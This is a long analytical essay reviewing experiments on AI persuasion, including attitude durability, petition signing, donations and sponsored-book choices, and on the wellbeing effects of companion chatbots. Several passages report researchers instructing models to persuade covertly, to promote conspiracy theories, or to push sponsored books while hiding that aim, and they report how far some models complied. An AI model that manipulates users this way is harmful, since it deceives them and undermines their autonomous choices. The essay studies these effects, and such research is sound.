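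Researchers usually check whether the groups dropped out at the same rate. Lin and colleagues found no significant difference. They also compared the returning members of each group on more than 20 characteristics measured at the start, such as initial preference, and found only small differences. These checks are useful, but they can miss differences in why people left. Two groups can each lose 16 percent of their members, and the people who return can have similar starting characteristics, even if one group lost people who disliked the AI and the other lost people who were busy. It would help to compare how much the attitudes of those who left and those who stayed had changed immediately after the conversation.

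Another check is to replace each missing answer with that person's first answer, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for people who left before their second rating. At a follow-up, this assumes that any effect on the missing people has completely disappeared. Suppose each group starts with 100 people. In the persuasion group, 80 return with an average change of 5 points, and in the comparison group, 90 return with an average change of 1 point. The difference among returners is 4 points. Counting everyone who left as unchanged lowers the averages to 4.0 and 0.9, and the difference to 3.1 points.

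A result that holds up under this method doesn't depend on assuming that the people who left were as persuaded as those who stayed. When Lin and colleagues applied the method, their slope fell from 0.34 to 0.25. They describe the method's assumption as very conservative, but it is not the worst case. If the 20 people who left the persuasion group had been annoyed enough to move 5 points the other way, that group's true average would be 3 points, only 2 points above a true average of 1 point in the comparison group.

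Carrying the first answer forward also can't fix a flawed measure. The slope of 0.25, like the slope of 0.34, still includes changes that the AI did not cause.

### Do beliefs about facts last longer than feelings?

The longest-lasting result comes from an earlier study, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). People's belief in a conspiracy theory they themselves had described was about 20 percent lower after they talked to an AI, and the reduction was about the same two months later.

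Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, found almost the opposite for feelings about political parties. In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. At least four weeks later, 82 percent completed a follow-up, which Kim and colleagues presented as an unrelated study. Presenting it this way should reduce the wish to please and to be consistent, at least among people who believed it. The return rate did not differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.165).

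The comparison group talked to a member of their own party who agreed with them. Compared with them, people who talked to an opponent who agreed with them became less polarised. The gap between their warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by 5.3 points, from a starting average of 47.5. They also saw the other party's position on the issue as 11.3 points closer to their own. Neither effect was statistically significant at the follow-up.

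Only one effect in the study clearly lasted. People who talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them saw their party as 5.4 points further from their own position, and the difference was still 3.9 points at the follow-up.

The table puts these results next to the others. The last column leaves out effects for which a share isn't available.

| What researchers measured | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share remaining |
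|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | Two months | About 20% lower | About 20% lower | About 100% |
| Support for British policies | One month | About 9 points | About 3 points | 36–42% |
| Preference for Trump or Harris | Over a month | About 3 points | Under 1 point, not significant | 26% |
| Warmth gap between parties | At least four weeks | 5.3 points | Not significant | |
| Perceived distance from the other party | At least four weeks | 11.3 points | Not significant | |
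| Perceived distance from own party | At least four weeks | 5.4 points | 3.9 points | 73% |

One somewhat plausible reading is that changes in factual beliefs outlast changes in feelings. Someone who learns why a piece of evidence for a conspiracy theory is wrong may never hear a good reply, so she has little reason to change her mind back. But news, friends and social media renew feelings about a political party every day, so the effect of a few minutes with a polite chatbot doesn't last long.

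The results of Kim and colleagues don't fit this reading very well, though. The largest change in the study was in people's beliefs about where the other party stood, which is a question of fact, and it was no longer detectable after a month. The only effect that clearly lasted was also on a factual belief, about where people's own party stood.

The evidence that feelings faded is also weaker than it looks. The standard error of the effect that lasted was 14 percent larger at the follow-up than at first. If the standard errors of the other effects grew by the same proportion, and 40 percent of each effect remained, the study had about a 90 percent chance of detecting the effect on perceived distance from the other party, but only slightly more than a 50 percent chance of detecting the effect on the warmth gap. So Kim and colleagues have good evidence that most of the change in beliefs about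 the other party disappeared, but the change in feelings may not have faded any faster than support for policies did in the British experiments.

In those British experiments, the AI was most persuasive when it used many factual claims, yet most of its effect on opinions was gone within a month. Arguments based on facts evidently don't guarantee lasting attitudes. People may have still believed the facts but given them less weight later. Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't test this, because their follow-up measured opinions on policy, not beliefs about the facts.

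The conspiracy study also differed from the others in ways unrelated to facts and feelings. Participants explained their own reasons for a belief, and the AI could answer those reasons directly. Most people also hear far fewer new arguments about an old conspiracy theory than about a presidential candidate during a campaign. How long a change in attitude lasts may depend on how often people hear opposing arguments, regardless of whether the question is factual.

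A single experiment could separate these explanations better than any comparison between studies. An AI could explain to a random half of participants that foreign aid is about 1 percent of the US federal budget. Researchers would then measure everyone's estimate of that share, support for aid and warmth towards the party that favours it after a day, a week, a month and six months. If the estimates stayed accurate while support and warmth drifted back, that would be good evidence that factual beliefs last longer. To test the other explanation, they could send regular arguments against foreign aid to a random half of each group and see whether the effects faded faster in that half.

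## Actions measured alongside attitudes

Someone can think better of a cause after talking to a chatbot and still do nothing about it. Many researchers therefore use behavioural measures, which record what participants do, such as signing a petition or giving money. Acting usually means giving up time, money or privacy, so people have a reason not to do it just to be agreeable. Safety claims are also often about actions. For example, a warning that AI could swing an election is about votes, and support for a candidate matters mainly because it affects how people vote.

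A brief change of attitude can also have lasting consequences if it coincides with a chance to act. If a person's opinion shifts for a week and then shifts back, the change may leave nothing behind in their attitudes, but a charity keeps any money they gave during that week.

Some measures that sound like behaviour are stated intentions. A parent who says she will probably vaccinate her child has not yet done so, and she can say it without giving anything up. Someone who gives away 50p of a study bonus has acted, but the sum is small, she has only just received the money, and she decides within the survey, minutes after the conversation. People vote or spend their own money later and elsewhere, when they are busy and others are also trying to influence them. An effect on intentions may therefore not carry over to small actions, or an effect on small actions to large ones.

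### Signing a real petition

The petition experiments by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues fall between the last two kinds, because participants signed inside the survey but their names went to a real campaign. The two experiments involved 14,779 people in the UK, some of whom took part in both. Participants rated their support for a petition and for the organisation behind it, exchanged messages with an AI, and then gave both ratings again. The petitions called for changes such as electoral reform, limits on facial recognition and better treatment of mother pigs.

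The researchers told the AI to persuade people to sign the petition without revealing that this was its aim. About a fifth of participants instead had a neutral conversation about a topic such as fluoride or recycling. Participants in both groups could then sign the petition in a pop-up window by entering their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

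The first experiment also let participants donate from a bonus of between £0.50 and £4, or earn the organisation 3p each time they clicked a button. The clicking task measures effort instead of generosity, so a participant who needs her bonus can still show that she cares.

### Do larger changes in attitude bring more signatures?

Most research on AI persuasion measures only attitudes. This research is a reasonable guide to which systems are dangerous if the models and instructions that change attitudes most also produce the most action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested this by estimating each AI version's effects on attitudes and on signing. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across 8 in the second. They conclude that findings about attitudes may generalise poorly to behaviour.

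These correlations are much less precise than the number of participants suggests, because each one rests on 15 or 8 data points. Fisher's transformation gives an approximate confidence interval for a correlation *r* across *n* versions:

*z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)*

For the first experiment, *z* is 0.05 and its standard error is 1 ÷ √12, or 0.29. The 95 percent interval for *z* runs from −0.52 to 0.62, which converts back to correlations from −0.47 to 0.55.

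| Experiment | Versions of the AI | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 |
| Second | 8 | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 |
| Both, if the true correlation is the same | 23 | 0.09 | −0.37 to 0.51 |

The results of both experiments are compatible with a true correlation of 0.5, which would make attitudes a fairly useful guide to action, but also with a moderately negative correlation. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues correctly report finding no evidence of a relationship, but their data don't rule one out.

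Chance error in the measured effects makes a relationship between them harder to detect. Each version in the second experiment had about 1,000 participants, so chance alone would give the signing rates a standard deviation of up to 1.6 percentage points, even if all eight versions worked equally well. The measured differences between versions were small, so much of the variation could be chance. If chance accounted for half of the variation in each outcome, a true correlation of 0.36 would appear as 0.36 × √(0.5 × 0.5), or 0.18.

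A bias in the other direction is also possible. The same people supplied both outcomes, so a version that happened to get easily persuaded participants would look good on both.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also found that giving people information drove the changes in attitude, as in earlier research, but they found no evidence that it drove action. This is some reason to doubt that attitudes and actions respond to the same methods, though the effects of information on attitudes and on actions may not differ.

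### Changing minds and mobilising supporters

The most useful result in the petition experiments may be that attitudes moved among non-supporters, while action rose among prior supporters. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues counted people as prior supporters if they first rated the petition above 5 on the seven-point scale.

The scale is part of the explanation. Someone who starts at 7 cannot score any higher, but a conversation can still get her to sign. Moving from 3 to 4 is a noticeable change of mind for someone who still does not want to sign. In the invented numbers below, half of the participants belong to each group.

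| | Change in support (seven-point scale) | Signed after unrelated chat | Signed after persuasive chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-supporters | +0.6 | 5% | 7% |
| Supporters | +0.1 | 40% | 70% |
| **Everyone** | **+0.35** | **22.5%** | **38.5%** |

Nearly all the extra signatures came from people whose opinions hardly changed. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row could easily miss this and conclude that the AI had persuaded people, who then signed.

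Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the real pattern, because it should affect supporters about equally after either kind of chat.

If the pattern holds for elections, a campaign could gain votes by using AI to get its own supporters to the polls, and a before-and-after attitude survey would show almost no change. The survey would also give a false alarm about an AI that made opponents slightly less hostile without changing what they did.

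### Giving away a bonus

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their contest between AI and human persuaders with a fundraising test. Participants chatted by text for about ten minutes with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and did not learn which. The canvassers came from a UK firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

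The AI raised the average donation by 21.3p compared with the neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6p, so the AI's effect was more than three times as large. An earlier version of the paper reported increases of 17.2p and 6.4p, a ratio of nearly three. The ratio is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for the canvassers' effect in that version ran from 0 to 12.8p. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was much clearer, at 10.8p in the earlier version, with an interval from 6.4p to 15.1p.

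These are small sums, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. The money was also a bonus, which people may give away more readily than their wages. A charity usually wants larger or regular gifts, and someone who gives away an extra 15p might not agree to £10 a month. The canvassers had to type, so they couldn't use the facial expressions and tone of voice they normally rely on. The experiment is good evidence that AI can raise more than professionals in a short text chat, but it is little evidence of which would raise more on a doorstep.

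In September 2026, the researchers invited participants back and gave them a new £1 bonus. A median of 4.5 months had passed, and the conversation no longer had a detectable effect on donations. The first result still stands, because Save the Children still has the original money. But the follow-up suggests that the AI mostly influenced one decision and did not make people much more generous towards the charity in general. The follow-up was not preregistered and could have missed an effect of a few pence.

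### Believing a conspiracy theory and posting about it

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied what people would say in public. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the AI argued against it.

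In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people also wrote a social media post about the theory both before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. Costello and colleagues did not ask anyone to publish a post, because they did not want to spread conspiracy theories. The posts therefore measure a stated intention, even though writing one takes more effort than moving a slider.

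Arguing against the theory reduced the share of participants who would post in favour of it by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against it by 22.2. The table shows what happened when the researchers told four models to promote the theory.

| Model | Change in belief (0–100) | Change in share who would post in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 points (*p* = 0.057) |
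| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 points (*p* = 0.061) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4 points (*p* = 0.66) |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 points (*p* < 0.001) |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the theory, which explains its results. The other three models clearly changed people's beliefs but barely changed their posts. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share than about what they believe, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation.

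The effect on posts is probably not zero, though. None of the three increases is statistically significant on its own, but working backwards from the *p*-values and pooling them gives an increase of about 8 points, with a rough 95 percent interval from 2 to 14. That is a third of the effect of arguing against the theory, close to what Costello and colleagues found when they excluded conversations in which the AI did not follow its instructions.

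None of the four experiments included an unrelated chat. Costello and colleagues justify this by citing earlier studies in which such a chat hardly changed beliefs, but those studies did not measure posts. Suppose that simply writing about a doubtful theory for the second time makes people less keen to share it, and that this lowers the proportion who would post in favour by 8 points in every group. Promotion would then have a true effect of +16 and arguing against the theory −16, so the two would be equally strong. A drift that large seems unlikely, but an unrelated chat would have ruled it out.

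Costello and colleagues also argue that their results are not due to demand, because demand would have been equally strong for beliefs and posts, yet only beliefs changed much when the AI promoted a theory. This shows that participants didn't go along with the AI on everything, but demand may well have differed between the two measures. Rating a theory as more likely takes one click, while endorsing it in a post means writing it in one's own words for researchers to read. Participants may also have assumed that academics want less misinformation online, whichever side the AI took.

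This explanation also fits the finding that the difference in posts between the two groups was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's position. These people may have become more cautious after hearing the objections, as Costello and colleagues suggest, or written what they thought the researchers wanted.

### Choosing a sponsored book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments that measured a choice participants believed was real. The researchers asked 2,012 American eBook readers to pick a book to keep from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Of the books participants saw, the researchers had randomly marked a fifth as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time.

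When participants used a search engine that listed sponsored books first, 22.4 percent chose one. The figure was 26.8 percent with a chatbot that put sponsored books first but did not promote them. It was much higher when the chatbot had instructions to persuade.

| Chatbot's instructions | Chose a sponsored book | Identified what the chatbot was promoting |
|---|---|---|
| Promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
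| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels for participants | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but hide the intent to persuade | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence. In all three versions, the chatbot praised sponsored books and was lukewarm about the others. Sponsored books did best in conversations where it expressed more doubts about the alternatives. The researchers did not vary how much doubt it expressed, so the doubts may not have been the cause.

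This design avoids several problems with attitude ratings. There is no first rating that could regress to the mean, and because sponsorship was random, the promoted books were no better on average than the rest. Demand is also less of a concern, because participants who want to help the researchers by choosing a sponsored book must know which books are sponsored. Even if everyone who identified the promoted books chose one only to be helpful, that would leave 61.2 − 17.9, or 43.3 percent, well above the 26.8 percent for the chatbot that did not persuade. The same calculation for the chatbot that hid its intent leaves 31.2 percent, only 4.4 points above that baseline.

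A participant could still follow the chatbot's recommendation without thinking about sponsorship, because following it seemed to be the point of the task. She might choose more carefully if she were spending her own money.

After choosing, participants could keep the book or swap it for $1. They kept sponsored and other choices at similar rates in all five conditions, which Salvi and colleagues interpret as genuine conviction. But a dollar is too little to test this well. Someone who values her favourite book in the list at $6 and the promoted one at $3 would refuse $1 for either, even if the chatbot had steered her to the promoted one. A better test would offer to swap the promoted book for another from the same list. When the researchers revealed the chatbot's aim, the share of participants keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points.

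Salvi and colleagues discovered after collecting the data that they could not deliver the books, so they paid participants the price of the book they had chosen. Nobody knew this when the choices were made, so it should not have affected the results.

### Can an action be a demand effect?

Researchers often treat actions as evidence against demand effects. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), which reports a field experiment during the 2024 US elections, does this with donation choices, YouTube viewing histories and official turnout records. Demand effects were a reasonable concern because 73 percent of respondents listed understanding the creators' effects on political attitudes as a possible purpose of the study. Turnout records are strong evidence because a person has to vote to appear in them. Donations are weaker evidence if people know the researchers will see what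 they give.

Experiments show that actions can respond to experimenter demand. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth measured demand with 11 economics tasks, all of which were choices about money or effort. In one version, the same people divided money with a stranger both with and without a push from the researchers. They report in their online appendix that a push to give more raised giving by 0.51 SD, and a push to give less lowered it by 0.38 SD. Of the 266 people pushed to give more, 180 gave more than they did without the push and 7 gave less.

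The average gaps in the economics tasks, 0.13 SD after a hint and 0.6 SD after a direct request, can be roughly converted to percentage points for a petition. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 50 percentage points, so the gaps would be at most 6.5 and 30 points. By this estimate, a hint of that strength could not explain the petition effects of 12.8 and 19.7 points, but a direct request could.

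The AI in the petition experiments asked people to sign, but complying with that request is not obviously a demand effect. People sign petitions on the street to be polite or to end a conversation, and a campaign using a chatbot would benefit from the same tendency, so the estimate of the chatbot's effect should include this kind of compliance. The confound is compliance with the researchers, which would disappear if the same person met the same chatbot outside a paid study.

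Researchers could separate demand effects from other causes of signing by telling some participants that they hope people will sign and others that they hope people will decline. Until someone does this, the best argument against demand effects in the petition experiments is that signing required a real name and email address. It is hard to believe that one participant in five would give these only to please a researcher, though some probably would.

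### Making compliance less likely

Attaching a real cost to an action helps, but a small cost does not rule out experimenter demand. In one experiment in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017), participants could donate their whole 50-cent fee at the end of a survey. A brief moral message still increased giving, and the authors concede that experimenter demand may have caused the increase. The sums in AI studies are often only slightly larger, such as the $3 bonus that Americans could give up in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

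Researchers can test whether higher costs reduce experimenter demand. In the registration for *Measuring Experimenter Demand*, Haushofer, Quidt and Roth (2017) planned to vary both the pressure from the researchers and whether the choices involved real money. Researchers could use the same design in a persuasion study to find how large a donation has to be before people stop making it to please them.

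Privacy helps only if participants believe they have it. The petition researchers did not store names or email addresses, but they recorded who signed, and participants could have guessed this. A more private method would give people a link to an outside website and compare the total number of signatures from each group, without recording who signed.

Data from ordinary use of a website avoid the problem, because the users aren't study participants. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.5 million Change.org petitions to examine what happened when the site introduced an AI writing tool. The tool changed the text of petitions but not their outcomes. This doesn't contradict the petition experiments, because the tool helped people write petitions rather than persuading them to sign.

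Offering a choice between causes helps separate support for a particular cause from the wish to look generous. In the second petition experiment, participants could direct 25p to the organisation behind the petition, to the charity evaluator GiveWell, or to neither. Someone who only wants to seem kind can choose either organisation. The choice offers less protection against bias from participants who have worked out which organisation the study is about.

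A delay also makes participants less likely to connect a later request with the conversation, especially if the request seems to come from someone else. But persuasion also fades over time, so a delayed test is informative mainly when it finds an effect. The lack of an effect on donations after 4.5 months could mean that the AI's influence had worn off, or that some of the original donations were made to please the researchers.

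## Weeks of chatbot use and reported wellbeing

Studies of wellbeing usually last weeks, which gives influences other than the chatbot more time to affect how people feel. Many people also enrol when they feel unusually bad, so they would probably feel better later anyway.

People who use a chatbot for a month know they are using one, whereas a drug trial can hide who gets the real pill. Participants who expect a companion chatbot to help may therefore report that it did. Researchers can largely avoid this problem by comparing versions of a chatbot without telling participants which one they have. This shows whether one version is better than another, but not whether people would be better off using neither.

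### Novelty can raise or lower ratings

Croes and Antheunis (2021) had people talk to the same chatbot seven times over three weeks. Over that time, their attraction to it fell and they told it less about themselves. The novelty may have worn off, but they may also have run out of things to tell it, or grown tired of the questions. The study had no control group, as Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, so it can't separate these explanations.

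Novelty can also make a chatbot look worse than it is. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager to form a relationship.

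After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people getting used to a chatbot they had found dull at first.

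The direction of such changes is hard to predict. In the same trial, people felt less understood by the AI as the weeks passed. But in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) found that people felt slightly more understood over three weeks. The two trials used different models, and half of the British participants discussed politics while all the Americans discussed personal matters. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

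Repeated measurement helps to distinguish novelty from lasting effects. The table shows invented differences in wellbeing between a chatbot group and a comparison group.

| What the chatbot does | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleases people only while it is new | +4 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps steadily | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Takes some getting used to, then helps | −2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
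| Pleases people, then crowds out their friends | +4 | +1 | −2 | −3 |

A one-week study could fail to distinguish a harmless chatbot from a harmful one. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a wellbeing app called Flourish, compared users with a control group at two, four and six weeks. The researchers predicted that the app's advantage would grow, which is a good test because an advantage due to novelty should shrink.

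The comparison group matters as much as the number of measurements. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants' sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions of the AI, with most of the rise in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. Sadness rose only somewhat faster with the relationship-seeking versions (*p* = 0.045). Without a comparison between versions, the overall rise could look like attachment caused by a warm personality.

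An active comparison activity can have its own novelty effect. If the comparison group plays word games every day and reports lower wellbeing as the games become boring, the chatbot will seem increasingly beneficial even if its users' wellbeing stays the same.

### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. All nine resulting groups used a chatbot.

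Loneliness fell slightly across the groups, and so did time spent with other people. Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes, since every participant used a chatbot. The changes therefore don't show that ChatGPT reduces loneliness or makes people less sociable.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people had been at the start, but they did not assign how long each person used the chatbot. Someone whose closest friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier and also talk to ChatGPT more.

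The differences between the assigned groups should be better evidence. Fang and colleagues report that, for the same daily usage, both voices left people less lonely than text did, and personal conversations left them lonelier than open-ended ones. However, the assigned version also affected how long people used the chatbot, from an average of 4.35 minutes a day with text to 6.16 with the expressive voice.

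Comparing people with equal usage undoes some of the randomisation. Six minutes a day is ordinary for someone assigned the expressive voice, but a text user who spends that long is unusually keen. If keen users tend to be lonelier, text will look worse than voice even if it has no effect on loneliness.

In a linear model, the difference without this adjustment is approximately:

*unadjusted difference = adjusted difference + coefficient per minute × difference in minutes*

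The reported coefficient for daily use is 0.03. If that is the change in loneliness for each extra minute, all three differences nearly disappear.

| Comparison | Adjusted difference in loneliness | Difference in daily minutes | Estimated unadjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice and text | −0.04 | +1.21 | 0.00 |
| Expressive voice and text | −0.03 | +1.81 | +0.02 |
| Personal and open-ended conversation | +0.03 | −0.90 | 0.00 |

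These estimates are rough because the coefficients are rounded, but the unadjusted difference is the one that randomisation supports. If longer use makes people lonelier, any loneliness caused by the extra minutes is part of a voice's effect, and an estimate of that effect should include it.

### People who would have changed anyway

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a trial run mainly by the AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 UK adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, between 6 and 8 percent of people had crossed a screening threshold for depression or anxiety, and the rate was about the same in both groups. Without the comparison group, ordinary change could easily have been mistaken for harm, because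 more than 100 people took an AI's advice on a personal problem and then got worse.

About 76 percent of people who discussed a problem with the AI said they had followed its advice. They reported a greater improvement in wellbeing than those who hadn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some people may be prone to report both following advice and feeling better, perhaps because they think the researchers expect it.

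The randomised comparison found no lasting benefit from advice on personal problems. Right after the conversation, the combined wellbeing score was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group, by 0.09 (95 percent interval, 0.03 to 0.15). By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Because every participant talked to an AI, the trial can't show whether chatting about hobbies was better than having no chat.

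Trials of therapy chatbots recruit people because they are distressed, so large improvements are likely even without treatment, as happened in the waiting-list group of the social anxiety trial. Subtracting the waiting-list group's improvement from the chatbot group's corrects for this, but a waiting list can introduce another error. People who know that treatment is coming may put off seeking other help, which would make the chatbot look better than it is.

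*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports that one session with a chatbot produced a sustained reduction in distress. Heartbreak usually fades with time, and the trial accounted for this with a comparison group that only filled in questionnaires. That comparison doesn't account for the hope or attention that comes with being given something to try.

The main measurement was taken after seven days, and an exploratory one after a month. For the one-month measurement, the researchers invited people from the chatbot group only if they had finished both the conversation and the survey after it. Control participants had to finish only a short survey. People who found the chatbot unhelpful and left partway through were therefore missing from the chatbot group, while the control group had no equivalent loss.

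### Three weeks with a companion

Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika, a companion app, or play word games without AI for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants completed surveys on days 1, 7, 14 and 21. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships.

This result rules out a large effect but not a small one. If first and last loneliness scores correlate at 0.8, a trial of this size has a margin of error of about ±0.17 SD and an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.25 SD.

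Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. They suggest that chatbots affect people's social lives through this perception. But participants rated the impact themselves, and the researchers could not assign them to see Replika as humanlike. Someone who tends to give strong answers would score high on both questions. The main impact score also measured only the size of the impact, so someone who thought Replika had helped a great deal got the same score as someone who thought it had done great harm.

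Kirk and colleagues had a much larger sample, so they can rule out smaller effects. After a month, users of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI differed by 0.00 SD in emotional health (95 percent interval, −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 SD in social health (−0.02 to 0.10). This is strong evidence that the AI's warmth made little difference to wellbeing over four weeks. Both kinds of AI could still have helped or harmed users to the same extent.

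Kirk and colleagues compared a month-long trial with a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. People who discussed politics with it for a month had better emotional health than those who had one conversation, while people who discussed their feelings did not. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the difference may have other causes. They did randomly assign topics within the trial, where discussing feelings left people's emotional health 0.06 SD lower than discussing politics did. This small effect could mean that discussing politics helped or that discussing feelings hurt.

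In the same study, 23 percent of participants came to like the AI less but became sadder when conversations ended, which was reported as a sign of growing dependency. Overall, 41 percent came to like the AI less and 68 percent became sadder when conversations ended. If the two trends were unrelated, 28 percent would show both by chance, which is more than the 23 percent observed. The comparison between versions of the AI is more informative. About one extra person in 23 showed the pattern with relationship-seeking AI (one-sided *p* = 0.025).

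Ibrahim and colleagues found a clearer social effect in a three-week study of 1,364 American adults. Participants either had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI (one that affirms whatever the user thinks), a neutral AI or a challenging AI, or did not use an AI for the study. People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The two groups did not differ in mood or in time spent with others.

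Participants did not know which version they had, and both groups spent their time in the same way, so novelty and expectations are unlikely to explain the 0.19-point difference between them. But the difference could arise because the sycophantic AI lowered satisfaction or because the neutral one raised it. It is hard to tell which by comparing them with the group without AI, because that group answered only the first and last surveys, while the others answered questions after every session. Answering questions about their relationships so often may change how people see them.

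### Relief that lasts for an evening

Short studies have given more hopeful results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues had people chat with an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell after each day's session. On four of the seven days, people who had just chatted were significantly less lonely than a control group.

This does not contradict the longer trials, because loneliness can fall after each session without falling over the longer term. Someone's score on a loneliness scale could drop from 40 to 33 every evening and return to 40 by the next afternoon, leaving her as lonely at the end of the week as at the start. De Freitas and colleagues also found that loneliness fell gradually over the week in the chatbot group, but a trend within one group could have other causes.

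*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) compared three daily activities over two weeks among 296 first-semester university students: texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another new student, and writing a short journal entry. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, loneliness fell by about 9 percent among those who texted a student and by about 2 percent in each of the other groups. Without the journal group, the 2 percent drop among chatbot users might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

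The table compares these results with those of the longer trials.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 1 week | A control group | Less lonely just after chatting, on four of seven days |
| Li | 2 weeks | A one-sentence journal | No greater fall in loneliness |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness |
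| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder AI | No clear difference in social health |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of ChatGPT | Slightly less lonely in all groups |

The time of measurement probably explains most of the difference. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students in Li's study had less negative mood after chatting with Sam, but were no less lonely after two weeks than the journal writers. Both results came from the same sample and comparison, so differences in these can't explain the contrast. The test is imperfect because mood and loneliness are different things. Kirk and colleagues similarly found that warm AI improved people's mood during conversations but not their wellbeing after a month.

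The comparison condition also matters, because a chatbot can easily look beneficial compared with doing nothing, but less so compared with talking to another person. An earlier experiment in the published version of *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) found that a companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person did. In Li's study, a chatbot did not do as well as a person over two weeks. However, Li's human pairs had an advantage because they met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting, as Petrova (2026) notes in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*.

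Differences in the samples could also matter. Most of Li's students were not very lonely and were surrounded by possible friends. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, told UBC that chatbot companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. None of these trials rules that out. A study could test both explanations by recruiting isolated and well-connected people, randomly assigning a chatbot or a journal within each group, and asking about loneliness right after the activity and again the next morning.

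### Lonely people seek out companions

In trials, researchers tell people to use a chatbot, often for ten minutes a day, and most trials end within a month. Observational studies can follow people who chose a companion themselves and have used it for years. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and resurveyed 439 of them about a year later.

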